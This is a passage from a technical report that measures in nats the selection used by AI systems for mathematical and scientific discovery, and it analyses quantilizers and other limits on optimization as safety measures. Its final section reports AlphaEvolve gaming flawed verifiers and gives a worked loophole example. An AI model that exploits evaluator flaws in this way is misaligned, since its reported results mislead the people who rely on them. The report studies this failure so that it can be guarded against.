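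Aygün and colleagues attribute the exception to GPT-5's strong first attempts on the cell data, and expect more tasks to saturate this way as models improve. But a stronger model does not always narrow the gap between independent sampling and search. On the flu task, the gap is largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they describe as state of the art when the paper came out.

ERA also beat both AIDE and the best of 1,000 calls, on average, across 16 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. This is weaker evidence, because the developers had tried many designs and kept the one that did best on these same competitions.

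### Research ideas in the prompt

Most of ERA's best results came from prompts that included a research idea, such as a summary of a published method. For the cell data, Aygün and colleagues ran searches on 87 methods: 11 basic ones, 55 combinations of two of these, and 21 ideas from other AI systems. Forty of the 87 beat every published method on a public leaderboard, so a method picked at random had a 46% chance of success, a rarity of only 0.8 nats. That figure applies to a whole search of 500 programs, not to a single call to the model.

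The best one started from BBKNN, a published method that matches similar cells across batches. ERA improved it by first correcting the data with an older method, ComBat. This step first appeared in the 429th program, after 6.1 nats of sampling, and only one of three BBKNN runs found the combination. Yet when ERA received no research idea, two of three runs ended with a solution based on ComBat. The summary of BBKNN may have steered the model away from a technique it would otherwise have used readily, in which case the 6.1 nats partly reflect the prompt.

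If we treat this program as the winner of the whole project, the sample count rises to include the programs from every run. The 11 basic methods had three runs each. If the other 76 had one run each, the project had 109 runs of 500 programs, which gives 54,500 programs, or 10.9 nats. The claim that 40 methods beat the leaderboard doesn't need this correction, because the paper also reports the 47 that did not.

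Selection can also favor programs that fit quirks of the scoring data, so Aygün and colleagues tested the programs on separate data. On the integrals task, ERA improved its code using 19 integrals on which a standard numerical routine fails. The final program then solved 17 of 19 others to within 3%, so most of the improvement carried over to integrals not used for selection.

### Letting a model choose the node

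A search that ranks programs by score can neglect a good idea because its first implementation was poor. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an untuned Transformer that scores below an older type of network but might do better after tuning. The paper's system, ARTS, replaces the selection formula with a reasoning model that can read the code and logs of earlier experiments. The model judges whether a low score came from a bad idea or a faulty program, then chooses which experiment to build on. Across 22 machine-learning tasks, ARTS raised the average normalized score by 15.3% compared with leading methods.

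This makes the selection harder to measure in nats. The reasoning model receives a summary of the whole tree before it proposes the next experiment, so a lineage bound that assumes one parent per prompt no longer applies. The model also lists several hypotheses with a probability for each, and a separate program samples one. The model writes these probabilities as part of its answer, so unlike a policy prior, they need not match how often it would propose each hypothesis if asked repeatedly. Only those frequencies could serve as the base sampler's probabilities in a KL divergence.

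## Erdős problems: discoveries from few attempts

Most of the rarities in earlier sections are only lower bounds, because the base sampler never succeeded in the experiments. Current models, however, prove some open mathematical conjectures often enough that researchers can repeat an attempt and count the successes. (Conversions to nats, confidence intervals and unattributed examples in this section are original calculations.)

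The conjectures come from the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, which in October 2025 listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. A problem listed as open may therefore be famous and hard, or somebody may have solved it decades ago in a paper that nobody connected with Erdős.

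In this section, a draw is one complete attempt, during which the model may reason for hours, test its proof and correct mistakes. Feedback within an attempt is therefore part of the base sampler, like the searches that AlphaEvolve's programs run on their own.

### 700 problems and 13 meaningful answers

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checks them with its own verifier. Human mathematicians then graded the answers that passed.

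| Stage | Answers left | ln(700 / answers left) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 0 |
| Passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 | 1.2 |
| Received a definite grade | 200 | 1.3 |
| Technically correct | 63 | 2.4 |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 4.0 |
| Apparently new | 4 | 5.2 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 13 (6.5%) correctly addressed the question Erdős meant to ask. The graders therefore contributed −ln 0.065, or 2.7 nats, of selection. More than half of this, 1.6 nats, came from rejecting 50 valid answers to misread or badly stated problems.

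The 2.7 nats measure how far the accepted pairs of problem and answer lie from all the graded pairs. By the chain rule, this distance is the sum of a part from selection among problems and a part from selection among possible answers to the same problem. If Aletheia had a 6.5% chance of solving each of the 200 problems, all 2.7 nats would come from selection among answers, and each proof would have a rarity of 2.7 nats. If it always solved the same 13 problems and never the others, all 2.7 nats would come from selection among problems, and each proof would have a rarity of zero. With only one answer per problem, we can't distinguish these cases, so we can't infer from the 2.7 nats how rare any of the 13 proofs was.

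Nor is 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, Aletheia's success rate, because nobody graded the 488 answers that its verifier rejected.

Other evidence suggests that several of the 13 answers were quite probable for a model of this strength. Other groups obtained five of them independently before Feng and colleagues published. For problem 397, GPT-5.2 Pro and a proof system called Aristotle found the same simple counterexample as Aletheia. The problem is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, so the models may have seen a solution in training. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives problem 728 as an example of a different kind of easy target, a minor open problem that known methods could solve.

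Nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. As many as nine solutions had at one point appeared new, but the count fell to four as experts found earlier solutions. Finding these changed how many of the model's answers counted as new, but not the answers' probability under the model.

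### AlphaProof Nexus and its basic agent

Repeated attempts can separate the two kinds of selection. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, made such attempts with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. They compared four agents:

- The basic agent runs independent copies of a simple loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a proof, reads the errors from Lean's compiler and tries again. After each round it leaves notes for the next.
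- The second agent can also pass unproved steps to the original AlphaProof.
- The third adds evolution. Its copies share an archive of unfinished proofs, and the search favours promising ones as starting points. Lean gives no partial credit, so a cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs, and the system converts the rankings into ratings like those of chess players.
- The full agent uses both AlphaProof and evolution.

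The full agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, with up to 3,000 rounds each. It proved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Publishing only these nine would be a selection of 3.7 nats (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.4). The nine statements come from seven problems, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts four of these as unambiguously resolved.

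Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran all four agents on the nine solved statements. The basic agent made 100 independent attempts at each and solved all nine. For each statement, at least one success in 100 attempts implies with 95% confidence that the rarity is below 7.6 nats. FunSearch's admissible set had a rarity of at least 15.2 nats, although each draw there was a single short function.

The basic agent's attempts on the nine statements were new, so its success rates need no correction for how the researchers chose the statements. The rates don't measure how it would have done on the other 344, and it might have solved some of those even though the full agent failed.

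The full agent kept an advantage on problems 125 and 138, where it cost between a fifth and a half as much as the simpler agents. If the basic agent could make up the difference by repeating its attempts, evolution and AlphaProof together saved at most about ln 5, or 1.6 nats, of sampling. On the other problems, the full agent was about half as cost-efficient. The full agent's selection could in principle have been much stronger, since the archive version of the lineage bound is 64.9 nats for a ten-step lineage among 3,000 unfinished proofs, even if we trace only one parent per prompt.

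Tsoukalas and colleagues were surprised that the basic agent succeeded. When they planned the project, simple loops had done poorly on competition problems. They attribute the change to better language models and the value of compiler feedback.

### Success at fixed attempts and fixed spending

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested another simple loop, h1, on six of the same statements. h1 also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, but gave it better tools for searching Lean's library and testing parts of a proof. The table covers the five statements that all three systems solved at least once.

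| System | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Mean cost per success | −ln(success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 82.5% | $121 | 0.19 |
| Nexus, basic agent | 3 | 75.4% | $191 | 0.28 |
| Nexus, full agent | 1 | 76% | $317 | 0.27 |

These costs leave out groups of attempts that all failed. With failures included, h1 spent $138 on average.

If at least one of three attempts by the basic agent succeeds 75.4% of the time on average, a single attempt must succeed at least 37% of the time on average, which is a rarity of at most 1.0 nats. For h1, if each statement had 16 attempts, the 82.5% success rate means 66 successes out of 80. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is then roughly 72% to 90%, which is a rarity of 0.1 to 0.3 nats.

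One of the five statements could be harder than the others, which the average would not show. But even if h1 always solved the other four, its success rate on the fifth would be 12.5%, a rarity of 2.1 nats.

The sixth statement, problem 125, was harder for h1. All 16 attempts failed, so the success rate is below 17% with 95% confidence, and the rarity is at least 1.8 nats. Lean timed out on every attempt, so the obstacle may have been checking the proof rather than finding the idea.

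Allowing longer attempts also lowers the measured rarity per attempt, even when the model stays the same. One long h1 attempt cost $138, while groups of three shorter attempts cost $202 to reach the same success rate. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

Instructions can have a similar effect. With a limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six with one-line prompts, so the detailed prompts helped more than ln 6, or 1.8 nats, of sampling. They described the tools and the rules, and included an instruction not to give up just because a problem was open.

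Success was much less common on a broader set of problems. In tests by Moalla and colleagues, h1 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight of 236 open targets (3.4%) from a public collection of formal conjectures. That success rate corresponds to 3.4 nats of selection, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.2, but again we can't convert it into the rarity of a particular proof.

Even when proofs are formal, people still have to do some of the selection. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress that checking a proof does not establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem. For example, mathematicians have proved the Poincaré conjecture, but h1 produced a short disproof of a formal version that lacked a hypothesis.

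### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

The Nexus and h1 comparison used only statements that an AI system had already solved. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom avoided this selection with the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 of the problems still open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

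Five models each made one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Astra's success rate was 2 out of 68, or 2.9%, which corresponds to 3.5 nats, with a confidence interval of 2.3 to 5.6 nats. If the two successes had fallen at random among all 340 attempts, there would have been a 4% chance that both were Astra's.

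The researchers also made further attempts with Astra, using various budgets and settings. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, it resolved five conjectures.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Estimated rarity (nats) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 2.7 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 to 4.8 |
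| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 to 4.8 |

Another 56 conjectures had no successes in 172 completed attempts. Their average success rate is therefore below 1.7% with 95% confidence, which corresponds to at least 4.0 nats. Any one conjecture could still be much easier, since each had only two to five attempts.

Astra's two benchmark successes were problems 74 and 126, which it also solved in all its other attempts. Most of the 3.5 nats in the benchmark result therefore came from selection among problems, not from luck on a particular attempt.

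The rarity estimates for problems 548 and 571 are probably too low. These two problems stand out among 58 conjectures because each had one success, and some such successes would occur even if every conjecture were hard. Treating all 58 as equally difficult gives two successes in 178 attempts, or a rarity of 4.5 nats instead of 1.1. The true rarity of each is probably between these figures, and a few dozen more attempts at each problem would narrow the range.

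All ten resolutions of problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300. The four resolutions of the other three problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so Astra would have resolved none of those three under a strict $300 limit. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, most of it spent on failed attempts.

After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

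### New to mathematics but probable for the model

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The question had been open for 95 years when Astra showed, in two of four attempts, that the answer is no.

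A rarity of about 0.7 nats means only that this model, with these tools and hours of computation, finds a solution fairly often. It does not imply that the result was already known or that earlier mathematicians overlooked something easy. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts need time to judge how much is new.

Much of the selection may have happened in training, before the attempt began. A newer model may need one attempt where an older one would need thousands, but the selection pressure calculated from a single sample is ln 1, or zero.

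Newer models succeed more often on the same problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested several of them on 492 conjectures about integer sequences that AlphaProof Nexus had also attempted. Nexus resolved 9% (2.4 nats). At a similar cost, Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22% (1.5 nats) and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% (1.2 nats). The agents also differed, so we can't attribute the whole reduction in nats to the models. These figures are averages, and the change for a single conjecture could be far larger.

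Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the basic agent with two smaller Gemini models, and neither solved any of the nine Erdős statements. They do not report the number of attempts in the main text. If each smaller model also made 100 attempts per statement, it failed 500 times on the five statements in the h1 comparison. Its average success rate there would be below 0.6%, which corresponds to at least 5.1 nats, compared with at most 1.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using either smaller model as the reference would then add at least 4.1 nats to the measured rarity of the same proofs.

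We know much less about how often older models could reproduce Astra's results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on problem 74, but one failure shows only, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is below 95%. At $300 per attempt, it would cost about $20 million to run enough attempts, all of them failures, to show by the rule of three that a success has a rarity of at least 10 nats.

The reference could also be a single short answer from the current model, without long reasoning or a compiler. Astra's disproofs of problem 74 took 5 to 19 hours, and some of h1's successful attempts on other problems took hundreds of rounds of correction. Nobody has published how often a short answer would solve these problems, so the following table uses invented success rates for one conjecture. The last column applies the data-processing inequality to a full attempt by the current model.

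| Reference | Success rate | Rarity (nats) | KL divergence of a full attempt from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, full attempt | 90% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Older model, full attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | at least 5.9 |
| Current model, short answer | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | at least 10.0 |

The proof and the sample count are the same in every row. The first row is the right comparison for measuring how much the final search added. The second includes the effect of newer training, and the third includes the effect of long reasoning and compiler feedback.

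## What the estimates imply for quantilizers and other limits on optimization

Some proposals for making AI systems safer limit how far a system may move from a distribution that people already trust. The rarities in earlier sections help us judge these proposals, because they indicate how far a system must move to make a discovery. (Calculations without a named source in this section are original.)

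### The quantilizer and its harm bound

A system that always takes the highest-scoring action can do great damage if the score leaves out something people care about. In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a less extreme design, the *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might contain the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely each one is.

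Write P(x) for the base probability of an action x and Q(x) for the quantilizer's. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest, so every action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely. An action on the boundary may gain less. Hence Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q for every action. Now let c(x) be the harm that x causes, which is zero or positive. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

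Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x) c(x).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its base value. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. This is because, if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, the best strategy is to make the top-ranked actions as likely as that limit allows.

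Best-of-n has the same guarantee with q = 1/n, since it makes no output more than n times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling a language model many times and returning the top output as a naive way to build a quantilizer. However, if the base sampler succeeds with probability 1/n, a quantilizer with q = 1/n always succeeds, while best-of-n succeeds about 63% of the time. Without ties, the quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is exactly ln n, about one nat more than best-of-n's.

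The proof assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyzed the case where it also leaves out benefits. Suppose hidden harms exceed hidden benefits by an average of at most 1 under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer can lose up to 100 if there are no hidden benefits, but up to 1,090 if an action can have hidden benefits of up to 10. The loss can be larger because large benefits may offset large harms in the base distribution, and the quantilizer may favor the harmful actions over the beneficial ones. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

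Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scoring rules. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and when it was trained to maximize those points, it leaned over and fell. The quantilizers, which imitated the top-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximizers on the real goal in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. This value of q corresponds to 4.6 nats of selection, much less than the discoveries in this report required.

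### A harm ceiling for a discovery as rare as FunSearch's

FunSearch's control runs put the base probability of its admissible set below 2.4 × 10^(−7), with 95% confidence. A quantilizer that nearly always finds such a set needs a q of about 2.4 × 10^(−7) or less, so its limit on expected harm is at least 4.2 million times the base sampler's expected harm. If the base sampler produces some harmful output once in a billion draws, the ceiling on the quantilizer's probability of producing it is at least 0.4%. If the quantilizer only had to match FunSearch's success rate of 40%, the minimum factor would be 1.7 million and the minimum ceiling 0.17%.

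In nats, we can subtract the discovery's rarity from the harm's. The harm has a rarity of 20.7 nats and the discovery at least 15.2, which leaves at most 5.5 nats of protection. If the discovery's true rarity were 20.7 nats or more, the ceiling on the probability of harm would reach 100% and no longer limit the risk.

This is an upper bound on the probability of harm, reached only if all the harmful outputs rank within the top fraction q. If harm were unrelated to the score, its probability would stay at one in a billion, and if harmful outputs always scored badly, it would fall to zero. FunSearch's candidates were short functions for ranking vectors, and nobody has suggested that they were dangerous. However, FunSearch was not a quantilizer, and because it used feedback, its sample count of two million does not bound how much likelier a harmful output could have become.

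### The argument that discoveries need too much optimization

Critics of quantilizers argue that a setting strict enough to be safe is too strict to be useful. As *Quantilizers and Generative Models* puts it, a system that samples a single action from a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. The argument has four premises:

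1. The most valuable discoveries are rare under any base distribution that people have good reason to trust.
2. To make a discovery of base probability p nearly every time, a system must multiply its probability by almost 1/p.
3. A limit loose enough to allow this also allows some harmful outputs to become about 1/p times as likely.
4. Nobody can show that serious harm is rare enough under the base distribution for this to be acceptable.

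If all four hold, no value of q gives both reliable discoveries and an acceptable guarantee. The arithmetic of multiplying probabilities is hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about how rare discoveries and harm are.

Accepting a lower success rate doesn't help by itself. A quantilizer reaches the discovery with probability at most p/q and causes a harm of base probability h with probability at most h/q. If we make q a hundred times larger, both limits fall by a factor of 100, but we need about 100 times as many runs to get one discovery, so the ceiling on expected harm per discovery stays at h/p. A reply to the argument therefore has to offer a way to raise p, lower h, or prevent harmful outputs from having any effect.

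### A stronger base sampler

Newer models have a larger p. On the five Erdős statements in the comparison of proof systems, a single attempt by a simple agent succeeded at least 37% of the time on average. Reaching such results reliably would raise the upper bound on harm by a factor of less than three.

However, h now refers to the newer model. The training that made discoveries more likely may also have made harmful outputs more likely, and the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't cover that change. If training raised p from 2.4 × 10^(−7) to 0.37 and h from one in a billion to one in a thousand, h/p would only fall from 0.42% to 0.27%. Showing that h is small is also hard. By the rule of three, it would take three billion harmless draws to show with 95% confidence that harm occurs less than once in a billion draws.

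MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a language model asked to write what a capable and well-meaning person would do might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good, since that person's actions fit the prompt just as well.

### Quantilizing each step

A second reply is to apply a mild quantilizer to every step of a search. In the earlier example of a 30-tactic proof, the only workable tactic at each step has a 10% chance under the base distribution. If a perfect value estimate ranks the tactics, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the right one every time. Each step multiplies probabilities by at most 10, which looks harmless.

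The factors multiply along the chain, so a 30-step sequence can become 10^30 times as likely as under the base sampler, which equals 1/p for the whole proof. Quantilizing each step saves an enormous number of samples, but it doesn't lower the upper bound on harm. The lineage bound also multiplies across generations. With the 15 generations of 200 candidates assumed earlier for AlphaEvolve, a lineage can become up to 200^15 times as likely as its neutral counterpart, a log ratio of 79.5 nats.

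How much this matters depends on how harm arises. If each step can do damage only by itself, for example by wasting computing time, the expected damage at each step is at most ten times what an unselected step from the same state would cause, and the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the harm requires a combination of steps, such as ten edits that are harmless separately but together open a security hole, the expected damage can be 10^10 times what unselected steps would cause. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing complete plans avoids this multiplication across steps, but good plans are then as rare as before.

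Selection also affects the base distribution at later steps. The base distribution for step 12, for example, is what the model writes after seeing the program from step 11, which selection has already shaped. Trust in the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts may not extend to a prompt containing that program.

### Narrow domains and checked outputs

The most practical response is to choose tasks in which a bad output can do little harm. MIRI describes targeted-impact quantilization, which aims for low impact only within a specified domain. Program search in mathematics often comes close to this. The candidate programs run in isolation, and only a mathematical object, such as a list of vectors, leaves the computer. A short program can check that object. If the isolation holds and the object is harmless, h is close to zero for any q, and there is little reason to limit the search.

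Checking can take a lot of work even in mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces built from prime numbers. In three dimensions, Google's Deep Think reasoning system derived formulas for the sizes of AlphaEvolve's sets, and the researchers checked these against sizes they had computed for several primes. AlphaProof then translated one proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the researchers checked the argument by hand.

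Many valuable problems have no such check. MIRI's example is a system that lowers cancer rates by increasing deaths from another disease. An evaluator that measures only cancer would approve the system, and people might discover the harm only after using the result. This reply therefore works for discoveries like FunSearch's, but the original argument still applies to medicine or policy unless people test the outputs there with comparable care.

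### The same number of nats can carry different risks

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. A limit on KL divergence restricts only the average log ratio, so it protects much less against rare harms. Suppose a system behaves like its base sampler 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time produces a harmful output that the base sampler would produce once in a billion samples. The harm is now ten million times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have a q of 0.86 and could raise the probability of the harm by at most 16%.

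Averages are especially misleading when errors in the score can be huge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of the true value and an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding a level x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that with such errors, a system can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its true value is no better than the base sampler's.

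The proof moves a small amount of probability to extremely high errors. For example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, so the average error is 2. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a million draws. Raising their total probability to 1% lifts the average to 22, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 gives the same average with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. With a light tail, we can't make the divergence arbitrarily small this way. If errors exceed x with probability e^(−x), raising the average by 10 requires at least 7.6 nats.

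These are proofs that such systems exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that training may not produce them. They also studied a simpler optimizer that draws at random from all outputs above a score threshold. This is a quantilizer whose q is the chance of passing the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected outputs falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is then nearly always due to an extreme error. The harm bound still holds, but the benefit of quantilizing disappears. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the effect of optimizing a flawed measure depends on the tail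 of its discrepancy from the goal.

Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score text for training chatbots and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats, so using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by only about 0.02. But they could not rule out rare texts with far higher scores. Their positive results also assume that errors are independent of true value, which they do not expect to hold in practice.

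Other measures of distance give large ratios more weight. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio Q(x)/P(x), rather than its logarithm, and subtracts one. The table shows the highest probability that a one-in-a-billion harm could reach under each kind of limit. Each limit is just loose enough to permit the quantilizer in its row.

| Quantilizer permitted | Limit on largest ratio | Limit on chi-squared | Limit on KL divergence |
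|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 24 |
| q = 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 4 |
| q = 2.4 × 10^(−7) | 1 in 240 | 1 in 15 | 3 in 4 |

Every column in the last row corresponds to 15.2 nats, but the possible harm ranges from 0.4% to 76%. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments where systems could exploit a flawed reward. Chi-squared often worked better, which the paper attributes to chi-squared penalising behaviour outside the base distribution more strongly. The paper also found that comparing how often a system ends up in each situation worked consistently better than comparing only its choice of actions.

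### Evaluator loopholes

Discovery systems have already produced high scores without real value. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the problem setup instead of finding genuine solutions. Some verifiers tested a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, only at a finite number of points. Others relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. In some problems, the search also drifted towards trivial solutions, and the researchers had to design the verifier to avoid them.

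As an example of the first kind of loophole, suppose a verifier tests whether a function is positive by checking it at every multiple of 0.001. The function cos(2000πx) equals 1 at all of these points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes every test even though it is negative over half of each period.

The problem is older than language models. Carey lists simulated creatures that researchers tried to evolve to walk, but that grew tall and fell over to gain speed, and simulated swimmers that got free energy from numerical integration errors. A short disproof of a misstated Poincaré conjecture showed a similar weakness in formal proof checking.

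Counting nats can't distinguish such a result from a real discovery, because sample count, rarity and KL divergence don't depend on whether the selected output is genuine.

More selection can even make the result worse. Suppose one in 10,000 draws from the base sampler is a genuine solution that scores 100, one in a million is a program that exploits a loophole to score 110, and the rest score less than 100. With 30,000 draws (10.3 nats), best-of-n returns a genuine solution 92% of the time and the exploit 3%. With three million draws (14.9 nats), it returns the exploit 95% of the time.

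A quantilizer with q just above 1 in 10,000 would pick at random among the genuine solutions and the exploits, so it would return a genuine solution 99% of the time. Aminian and colleagues report a related effect for a smoothed version of best-of-n, which favours high scores without always taking the highest. Smoothing reduced the damage from optimizing a flawed score, especially when the score was poor. But choosing q well requires knowing roughly how rare genuine solutions are, which the developers of a discovery system usually don't know in advance.

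Developers can instead apply a second check that the search never used, such as a finer grid or exact arithmetic. If this check catches 99% of the exploits from the three-million-draw search and passes every genuine solution, 84% of the surviving results are genuine. That figure assumes one check of each search's final result. If the developers build the second check into the evaluator and keep searching, the search will also select for programs that the check wrongly passes.
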